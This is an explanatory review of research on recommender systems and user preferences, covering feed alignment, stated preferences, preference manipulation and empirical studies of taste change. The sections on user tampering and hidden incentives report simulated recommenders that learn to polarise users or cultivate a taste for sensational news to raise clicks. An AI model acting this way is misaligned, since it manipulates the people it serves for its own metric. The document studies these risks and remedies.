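Posts from accounts that people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with those people's own values, on a scale from −1 to +1. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Replies hardly matched them (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats).

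The premise seems to hold better for some actions than for others. Following an account or reposting something is usually an endorsement, while a reply may be an objection. If the algorithm counts an objection as interest, it will show the user more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation that still needs a causal test, and their records of users' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. In a second study, they again found a negative correlation between the algorithm's choices and Democrats' values, but a slightly positive one for Republicans. Values are also an indirect guide to what people want to read, since a pacifist may want to follow a war closely.

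### What it costs to steer a feed

A user who knows that her clicks train the feed can try to choose them more carefully. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses game theory to work out how much of a burden this is for her. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. A system that maximises engagement would play the singer instead.

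Her deliberate self decides whether to accept a suggestion, and impulse decides how long she then listens. To get calm music, she has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed until the system works out what she wants. When enough other users are happy to hear the singer, this is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of future suggestions she takes into account must exceed

reward from calm music ÷ (reward from calm music − reward from the singer).

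If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 5, she needs to look more than two suggestions ahead to steer the system. If the singer is worth 9, she needs to look more than ten ahead. Steering takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants. A user who does not look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the system in effect trains her.

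A button that takes a little effort to press can help her show what she wants without turning down every song. Suppose the singer is worth 8 to her, the effort of pressing the button takes away 1, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 suggestions to 3.5.

These results are theoretical. They assume that users know exactly what each option is worth to them, that the system accurately models how users behave, and, most importantly, that the system responds to the button. Carroll and colleagues noted that such controls often have little effect on existing platforms.

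### Ranking by what people say they want

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their words. What people say they want may not predict what they do, and they may tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. Surveys can also record prejudices that people still hold after reflection. Milli and colleagues found signs of this when they took roughly twenty tweets from each participant's feed, re-ranked them by whether the participant had asked for more like them, and kept the top ten.

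The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed built entirely on stated wishes might therefore be more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. These results come from a simulation with very few tweets, about half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had already selected.

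Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many companies train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, as YouTube does with its star ratings. They also agreed that this can improve retention. That is encouraging, but a consensus among experts is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Rankings still depend mostly on engagement, and the European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit wishes.

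Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use surveys that needs far fewer answers. A company could check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, and rely less on engagement if they do not. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. But they warn against simply minimising unwanted time, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about using it but also gets no benefit.

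Acting on the answers could cost a company money. In the example above, removing all moreishness would shorten the user's visit from 14 posts to 10 and raise her benefit from 1 to 5. With the same number of ads per post, she would see over a quarter fewer ads per visit, so the company would lose revenue unless she came back more often or its ads became more valuable.

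## Preference change and manipulation: definitions and a model

Ranking posts by what users say they want does not solve the problem if the feed has changed what they want. Someone who has seen little but sensational news for a year may sincerely ask for more of it, and her clicks will match her answer. Unlike Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, other researchers have built models in which recommender systems can change users' preferences, and have studied what the systems then do to users.

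### Three definitions and their borderline cases

A preference shift, meaning a change in taste while information and options stay the same, can be hard to tell from a gain in knowledge. Suppose a man finds jazz tedious but keeps going to a friend's concerts, and a year later he enjoys a recording that used to bore him. His taste seems to have shifted, but he may always have liked intricate music and only now learned to hear what the players are doing. In that case, only his knowledge has changed. Probably his taste and knowledge have both changed, and he could not say by how much.

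Formal models mostly set this difficulty aside. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how a person rates an outcome. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. A result about preferences in this literature may therefore apply equally to persuasion.

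An induced shift is a preference shift that would not have happened without the system. If a woman's music app plays only country, country may make up most of her listening after a year. If she has no other source of music, her limited options explain this, and her taste may not have changed. If she still picks country when she can choose from every genre, her taste has probably shifted. But the app induced that shift only if she would otherwise have kept her old taste, and she might have come to like country anyway because all her friends took it up that year. Calling a shift induced therefore requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

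Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement and serves the influencer's objective. Suppose a feed shows a mother several posts about a rare childhood illness and then a video by a calm, reassuring doctor. She watches to the end, feels grateful and comes back the next evening. Every post may be accurate. People who buy tickets to a thriller choose to be frightened and then relieved, but the mother did not know about the sequence, which earned the platform watch time. Most people would call it manipulation if an editor had planned it, but people disagree if ranking software arrived at it because anxious parents tend to finish reassuring videos. Some definitions require intent, while others depend only on how the influence works and whom it serves.

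Manipulation and preference change can each occur without the other. The mother was manipulated, but she still wants a healthy child. The jazz lover's taste may well have changed, though his friend hid nothing from him.

### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that software built to maximise clicks can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing her so that her clicks become easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin (2022) took the book as their starting point in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. They quote Russell as writing that such an algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", where the environment is the user's mind.

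A recommender system can get more clicks from users who are easier to predict. For example, one reader might click on half of the left-wing articles she sees and half of the right-wing ones, while another clicks on 90% of the left-wing articles and 10% of the right-wing ones. If shown equal numbers of each, both would click on half of the articles overall. But a system that knows their habits can show the second reader only left-wing articles and get 90 clicks per hundred, compared with 50 from the first reader. It would gain 40 clicks per hundred articles if it could change the first reader's preferences to match the second's.

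The argument requires only that the training method gives a recommendation credit for later clicks, that the data show some recommendations lead to more of them, and that people's preferences can change. The software does not need any concept of a mind. There is some evidence that preferences can change. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered participants' answers about their views. Many participants then changed their views to match the altered answers.

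### Ten rounds with one reader

In their 2022 talk, Carroll and colleagues illustrated the problem by contrasting dry journalism with sensational news. The same contrast can be modeled as a small decision problem, here with invented numbers. Software shows a reader one article in each of ten rounds, with the goal of getting as many likes as possible. She likes a dry article with probability 0.6 every time. She likes the first sensational article with probability 0.5, and each one she sees raises the probability for the next by 0.1, up to 0.9.

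Software that looks one step ahead shows a dry article in the first round, because the chance of a like is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a sensational article. Since the reader has seen no sensational articles, her taste for them has not grown, and the software makes the same choice in every later round. The expected total over ten rounds is 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 likes.

Software that plans over all ten rounds shows sensational news throughout and expects

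0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (6 × 0.9) = 8.0 likes.

It loses a tenth of a like in the first round, breaks even in the second and gains from the third onwards. The running totals show how far ahead it has to look for this to be worthwhile.

| Rounds planned | Expected likes, dry news | Expected likes, sensational news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
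| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

When the software plans for four or more rounds, changing the reader's taste is the better strategy. Nobody told the software to do this, but the change raises the number it maximises.

Now suppose that sensational news starts at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The short-sighted software compares 0.7 with 0.6 and shows a sensational article in every round. The reader's taste rises to 0.9, and the expected total is 0.7 + 0.8 + (8 × 0.9) = 8.7 likes. She ends up with the same taste that the planning software gave her in the first version. But the short-sighted software had no incentive to change her taste, because it counts only the current like and the change affects only later ones.

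Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test that separates the two versions. They say software exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not change preferences. When sensational news starts at 0.5, the planner is tampering, because it would show dry news to a reader whose tastes were fixed. When sensational news starts at 0.7, the planner would show it whether or not tastes were fixed, so there is no tampering, although the reader's tastes still change. Making the software short-sighted therefore prevents the shift only in the first version.

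Optimizing only for the short term can also cause problems. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves users disillusioned, so they click less later. Software that optimizes only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while software that optimizes further ahead avoids it. This problem was one reason YouTube explored optimizing over longer horizons.

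### Software that learned to polarise its users

The ten-round problem can be solved by hand. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning method would find this kind of strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward from each possible action.

Their simulated feed recommended 30 articles to one user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five users, labelled "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own. This rule simplifies the results of studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

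With a left-wing user, the software learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify her political leaning. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on but which hardened her views. In the second half it showed her left-wing articles, which she clicked on often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped. Recommendations did not change the centrist's tastes, and the software showed him what he already liked. The strategy also carried over to users it had not been trained on.

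An auditor who checked only whether users saw articles from the other side would have found many in the second quarter, when the software was causing the harm.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. It collected a similar number of clicks to the learning method. They found this worrying, because the learning method repeatedly settled on polarising users when a harmless strategy would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that a company could sometimes give up tampering without losing many clicks, at least where tampering gains as little as it did here.

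### When short-sighted software acts as if it plans

If the danger is that software plans ahead, one remedy is to train it only on immediate responses. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this is less reliable than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that software causes in its own future data, for instance by changing what users like or by driving some of them away.

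They say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the software's score, and hidden if the training method would not lead the software to adopt it. In the ten-round problem, the incentive to cultivate a taste for sensational news is present from the start, but it is hidden when the software looks only one step ahead. The worry is that a change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if nobody changes the objective.

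Their test was a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and in ordinary training such learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so the procedure copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner was still trained only on immediate reward.

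Krueger's team found the same pattern in a simulated news service. Seeing an article on a topic raised users' interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommenders predict clicks more accurately, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. These larger shifts appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their users.

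The researchers also tried a remedy. They rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed one set of users would move to another copy before the benefit arrived. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the simulated news service.

### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

In the 2022 paper that accompanied their talk, Carroll and colleagues proposed instead that before launching a new recommender, a company should forecast how it would change users and train it to avoid changes that look suspicious.

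A platform's records show what users saw and chose, but not what they preferred. To infer those preferences, the method assumes a formula for how people choose, in which a user is more likely to pick an item the better it matches her current preferences. A neural network then learns in three steps how preferences change, using data from past sessions.

1. From what a user has seen and chosen so far, the network estimates her preferences at the next moment.
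2. The formula turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next set of items.
3. Training compares the prediction with what she did pick and corrects the network.

To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it make recommendations to a simulated user. They draw her choice from the network's prediction, add it to her history and repeat. Many such runs show how the recommender is likely to change people's tastes.

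The team listed a few kinds of preference change that they considered unlikely to do much harm, rather than trying to define a good change. They called these kinds "safe" and treated any large departure from them as a warning. One is no change at all. Another is "natural" change, which ideally means the way a user's tastes would develop if she could see everything on offer and choose freely. No user can do this, so the team instead used the way her tastes would develop if a recommender picked items at random.

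The penalty works by scoring the user's choices from several points of view:

score = value by current preferences + *a* × value by initial preferences + *b* × value by natural preferences.

A recommender that leads a user towards things she would once have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the second. In the ten-round problem, ten sensational articles are worth 8.0 by the reader's taste at each moment but only 5.0 by her initial taste, while ten dry ones are worth 6.0 by both. If *b* is zero and *a* is 1, sensational news still scores higher, 13 to 12. The planner switches to dry news only when *a* is greater than 2.

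In their simulation, Carroll's team gave all three terms equal weight and compared four recommenders.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

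The planner without a penalty got the most engagement, and it pushed users' tastes far from where they started and into a narrow range. The items users ended up choosing had about zero value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far.

The penalised planner's high total is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to raise that total. The loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, but an advertising business would not. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender without a penalty, which is closer to what platforms have traditionally used.

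These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the network's forecasts, so the researchers also trained recommenders on those. The network forecast a total of 7.17 for the planner without a penalty, when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised planner, it forecast 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The forecasts were therefore accurate enough to identify the worse recommender, but not to measure how bad it was.

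### Which preferences should count?

The penalty gives weight to a user's earlier tastes, but it is not obvious that those tastes deserve it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine this question for AI systems in general. They represent a person's preferences as a function that scores outcomes, let an AI system's actions change that function, and ask which version of it the system should try to satisfy.

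The ten-round problem gives different answers for different versions.

| Whose taste counts | Ten sensational articles | Ten dry articles |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at each moment | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| The reader's at the start | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| The reader's at the end | 9.0 | 6.0 |

A recommender that plans ahead to maximise clicks in effect uses the top row, since each click reflects the user's taste at the time. Judging everything by her final taste is riskier still, because it ignores any objection she had before her taste changed. The paper suggests that the usual way of tuning chatbots on people's ratings resembles judging by final taste.

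Keeping to the reader's initial taste protects her here, but it would also stop the man in the earlier example from coming to like jazz. It also doesn't always prevent influence. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

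We cannot tell from the numbers which row is right. If the two kinds of article were pop songs and jazz records, the same numbers would describe a good music teacher's effect on a pupil, and most people would be glad that the pupil's taste had changed. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can turn an objectionable influence into a welcome one.

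They compare eight objectives, including the three in the table, and find that each one either permits harmful influence in some case or is so cautious that the system can hardly act. The most cautious objective allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. If the reader gets dry news by default, this rule forbids the switch to sensational news because it would make her initial self worse off. With the same numbers, the rule would also forbid what the music teacher does.

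### Simulated users, short horizons and no neutral baseline

All these experiments used simulated users whom the researchers had programmed to be changeable. Krueger's team stress that the shifts in their news service happened "by construction". Carroll's team say they chose a setting in which a planning recommender would act on its incentive. The simulations are good evidence of what optimising software does when it can change people's tastes, but only studies of real listeners and viewers can show how far real tastes move.

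Real users might also resist changes to their opinions. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who click less when their opinions have drifted too far from where they began. If both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from such a person's original views, her chance of clicking falls towards zero and the feed loses its direct influence on her. It can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. This result also comes from theory and simulation, and the model assumes that people notice the drift and want to undo it, which may not be true of someone who has come to love sensational news.

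Another objection is that most recommender systems do not plan. X's published formula, for instance, adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a single post. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that recommender systems had traditionally targeted users' current desires, but they described long-term optimisation as a growing trend and cited work by YouTube and Meta.

But a company can get the results of planning from short-sighted software by running A/B tests. Suppose staff add a bonus of 0.15 to the score of every sensational article in the ten-round problem. The software still looks only one step ahead, but sensational news now scores 0.65 against 0.6, so the software shows it from the start. The bonus would reduce likes in a test of one or two rounds, and the company would reject it. Over ten rounds it would raise likes from 6.0 to 8.0, and the company would adopt it. The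 outcome then depends on how long the test runs, however far ahead the ranking software looks. The population-based training used by Krueger's team worked in a similar way, by keeping whichever short-sighted learners had scored best, though the team did not simulate A/B tests.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no neutral baseline from which to measure a shift, and the random feed that Carroll's team used as "natural" is not neutral either. In the ten-round problem, a random feed would show the reader about five sensational articles, and by the end her chance of liking the next one would average about 0.88. The planner raises it to 0.9, which is almost no shift compared with the random feed but a shift of 0.4 compared with a feed of dry news.

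A user's initial preferences are not a neutral baseline, because earlier feeds may have shaped them before anyone measured them. Carroll's team suggest estimating how her tastes would have developed if she had used a different recommender from her first day on the platform, but that estimate depends on the same learned model. Software that protects initial preferences also has an incentive to resist changes that users make for themselves. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive to preserve preferences from having no incentive to change them. They generally favour having no incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

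The lack of a neutral baseline matters less when a company is choosing between two feeds. It has to show posts in some order, and it can compare where each feed would leave the same users. If the reader would end up at 0.5 with one feed and 0.9 with the other, the company's choice causes the difference, whatever her taste would have been without feeds. Deciding which outcome is better for her still requires a judgement about the news.

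## Whether recommendations change tastes in music, film and video

The reader in the ten-round problem came to like sensational news because, by assumption, each article raised her liking for the next. Real listeners' and viewers' tastes may change less easily. Experiments with songs, films and podcasts have found that recommendations change what people choose, but they can do so by giving people new options or information, without changing their tastes.

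### What a change in taste would look like

Suppose researchers at a music service randomly divide volunteers into two groups and fill one group's playlists with country music for six months. They then stop the playlists, give both groups the same app and wait two months. After that, they play everyone the same unfamiliar songs, some of them country, without titles or ratings, and let each person choose which to keep. If the country group still enjoys the country songs more than the other group does, and keeps more of them, its taste has probably changed.

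Both groups use the same app, so they have the same options. They hear the songs in full, so nobody has to guess what a song is like and differences in information matter less. The wait and the deliberate choice leave less room for habit, such as tapping whatever playlist is at the top of the screen. As with the man who came to like jazz, the test still can't distinguish a new taste from a better-trained ear.

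### One set of songs, eight different charts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment, which tested the effect of popularity rankings. These are simpler than personalised recommendations. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

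Downloads were more unequal in every world than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Inequality was greater still in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by popularity. A song's success also varied from world to world. The songs that people downloaded most when they couldn't see the counts rarely did badly, and the ones they downloaded least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

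Random assignment gave the worlds similar mixes of tastes, so differences in taste cannot explain why their charts differed. The counts showed people what others had chosen, and the ranked list also made some songs easier to find. Of the four kinds of change, these are changes in beliefs and opportunities. Each person took part only once, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's taste changed later.

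Music Lab also shows why a popularity chart is poor evidence of taste. Sensational videos that top a chart may owe part of their position to an early lead. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers inverted the songs' popularity rankings so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) examined a similar feedback loop as a source of political extremism, using simulations and experiments in which the activity of hundreds of people updated the rankings.

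### A predicted rating pulls the viewer's own

A recommender system can also influence how much people say they like something they have just watched. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments that tested this. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the 4.5 prediction gave the episode an average of 3.48, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

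The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers described the system as an early test version, so people were not just copying any number they saw. The effect also appeared in another experiment, where the researchers shifted real predictions up or down. In a third experiment, on jokes, each point added to a prediction raised people's ratings by about a third of a point.

The predictions in these experiments probably influenced participants as they decided what rating to give, rather than changing their taste. Some participants in the first experiment saw the prediction only after they had watched the episode, too late for it to affect how much they had enjoyed it. Their ratings still shifted by about as much as those of participants who saw it beforehand. Since the researchers took the ratings straight after the viewing, the results do not show a lasting change of any of the four kinds.

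The finding still matters for systems that learn from ratings. If a service displays a prediction of 4.5 and the viewer's rating moves towards it, that rating is partly circular evidence that the prediction was right. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

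### Films people did not know they would like

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by bringing it to her attention or by telling her that she will probably like it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two effects with an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. They analysed about 1,000 users over six months in 2021.

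For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly assigned one film to be available for recommendation, one to appear only in surveys and one to a control set. The surveys showed a film's title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give it and how sure she was. Survey-only films therefore got her attention without being recommended.

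The table shows the share of films that users reported watching, on the researchers' stricter measure. The second column is an intention-to-treat comparison because it includes films that never appeared in a survey or recommendation. The third column covers only groups of three films in which at least one appeared in either.

| Assignment of the film | All films | Groups with a film shown |
|---|---|---|
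| Control | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Available for recommendation | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Drawing attention to a film made little difference by itself, while recommending it roughly doubled viewing. The survey responses may help explain this. A recommendation made users surer about a film and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction, but only when they had been unsure about it. Recommendations also made users much more likely to open a film's details page. Aridor and colleagues therefore found that recommendations changed users' opportunities and, above all, their beliefs.

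This kind of learning can look like a change in taste. The site's similarity measure places *The Equalizer* among the films closest to *John Wick*. Someone who watches *John Wick* on a recommendation and enjoys it has good reason to think she will enjoy *The Equalizer* too. Her viewing history then suggests a growing taste for action films, though she may have always liked them and only just found out. The researchers found some evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar ones.

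The experiment did not test whether tastes changed as well. Each participant had also rated more than 100 films, so they probably knew their own tastes better than most people do.

### After the recommendations stopped

A Spotify experiment comes closer to the test for taste, because the researchers kept collecting data after it ended. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses data on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, each had a shelf of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, software chose the podcasts mainly on the basis of each user's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

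Personalised suggestions raised podcast streams by 29%, from about 8 to 10 per 100 users. Among people who streamed any podcasts, individual listening was about 12% less varied by category in the personalised group. Differences between listeners grew by 6%, so listening as a whole was spread over more subjects.

The personalised group also streamed 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, where the suggestions were the same for everyone. Holtz and colleagues thought this might mean that recommendations can affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a show through their personalised recommendations and later returned to it through their library. In that case, the recommendations changed which shows people knew about and perhaps started a habit.

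The researchers then followed both groups for two and a half months. Differences in the amount and variety of their listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The two groups saw podcasts on the home screen about equally often during this time, so the comparison meets the condition of equal options. It shows no sign of a lasting change in taste.

But the treatment was mild. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed one podcast, so the people who responded to it saw very little of it. In late May, Spotify also gave the personalised shelf to everyone, which could have helped the other group catch up. The result is good evidence that the effect of a brief nudge wears off, but weak evidence about the effect of using a feed every day for years.

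Other studies disagree about whether recommendations narrow people's choices. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which recommendations left each user's variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across users. Rystrøm's *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation* describes a 2014 analysis of MovieLens in which the variety of films that users saw fell slightly over time, but fell less for those who followed recommendations. People may therefore narrow their viewing even without recommendations.

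### The YouTube "rabbit hole"

The best-known claim about recommendations and taste is that YouTube leads viewers step by step from mild political videos to extreme ones. Early studies traced the links between videos. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than two million recommendations and simulated viewers who followed them. The simulated viewers could easily get from milder political channels to the "alt-lite", channels that flirt with white nationalism, but they could reach openly white-nationalist channels only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. The researchers also found that many people who commented on the most extreme channels had earlier commented only on milder ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev, who also traced links in 2019, concluded that YouTube mostly steered viewers towards mainstream channels.

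Studies of real viewers gave little support to the rabbit-hole claim. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no sign that recommendations were the main cause of far-right viewing. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 people in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites.

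Hosseinmardi, Ribeiro and others then used automated accounts to estimate what viewers would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. Both accounts in each pair first replayed the same real person's viewing history. One then continued with the videos that person had watched next, while the other followed only recommendations. In results published in 2024, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, especially when the person was a heavy viewer of partisan videos.

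The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Link-tracing shows where a viewer could go, and the chance of reaching even a rarely recommended channel grows with the number of recommendations followed. If 2% of recommendations lead to an extreme channel, someone who follows 20 at random has a 33% chance of reaching one, but a viewer who avoids such videos never will. Similarly, in an audit by Haroon and colleagues (2023) that used 100,000 automated accounts, at most 2.5% of recommendations led to channels that the researchers classed as problematic, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one. The dates of the studies also matter, because YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules.

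The automated comparison also lacks a neutral baseline. If years of suggestions had drawn a man towards partisan videos, it would attribute those videos to his own choices. An automated account has no taste to change, so the comparison shows only the opportunities YouTube offers to a person with a given history.

To learn whether recommendations change people, researchers have to vary the recommendations and then question the viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos, and gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23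 minutes and then answered questions about their views. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged in a 2023 version of the study that their experiments could miss a small but real effect. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people in each of two groups, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,400. Researchers need fewer people if they also ask about their views beforehand. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect from one sitting, but they measured political attitudes, which combine beliefs and values, and not which videos people would later choose.

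### How this compares with the modelled reader

The evidence that recommendations cause lasting changes in taste is weak. Of these experiments, only Spotify's followed people after the recommendations ended, and the effects mostly faded. The phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gives a stronger sign of a lasting effect, since people still used social media less six weeks after the payments stopped, but it measured habit rather than taste.

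None of these studies estimated how much each article raises the reader's liking for the next, which drives the result in the ten-round problem. In the model, this increase is 0.1, so software that plans four rounds ahead does better by showing sensational news. If it were 0.01, the software would have to plan 22 rounds ahead. Someone scrolling through a feed can pass 22 posts in a few minutes, so even a small effect could be worth exploiting if it lasted. If the reader's taste reset every night and she saw fewer than 22 articles a day, the software would do better to keep showing her dry news.

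## Likes, feeds and the way people communicate

Someone who plays a recommended song only listens, but people on social media also write posts and share pictures, and within minutes they see how many others approved. Those reactions may change how people communicate, even if recommendations have little lasting effect on what they like to hear or watch.

### Approval, example and argument

Social reinforcement is learning from other people's approval, so that a person does more of what earned likes and less of what did not. Norm learning is inferring what is usual in a group from what one sees there, and then fitting in. Suppose a woman joins an online group that opposes a new bypass. She posts a calm list of objections and gets two likes, then calls the councillors crooks and gets forty. If the forty likes lead her to do it again, that is social reinforcement. She would have learned a norm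 if she had instead spent a week reading, noticed that everyone called the councillors crooks, and done the same in her first post.

Persuasion changes what someone thinks about the subject itself. Bank records posted by a neighbour, for example, might have persuaded her that a councillor took bribes. Likes and examples can change her language while she still thinks the councillors are honest people with a bad plan. In practice, likes, examples and persuasion often mix, since forty likes may also convince her that she was right.

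A ranking algorithm can affect both social reinforcement and norm learning. It influences how many people see a user's post, and so how many likes the post can get. It also selects the posts from which the user learns what is usual.

### Posting when likes are plentiful

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) compared people posting on Instagram to animals in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal can press a lever for food whenever it wants. Animals press faster when food has been coming at a higher rate, because each minute of delay then means missing more food. The researchers proposed that people likewise post more often when likes have been coming at a higher rate.

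In their model, a user balances two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means missing likes. A simple version of the trade-off is

cost of a gap of *t* days = *C*/*t* + *R* × *t*,

where *C* is the effort of posting and *R* is the average number of likes per day. If *C* is 16 and *R* is 4, a gap of two days costs 8 + 8 = 16, while a gap of one day or four days costs 20. If likes rise to 16 a day, the cheapest gap falls to one day. Users don't have to do this sum. After each post, a user in the model compares the result with what she had come to expect and adjusts how long she waits.

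The team fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posted at a steady pace regardless of the response. Gaps between Instagram posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter.

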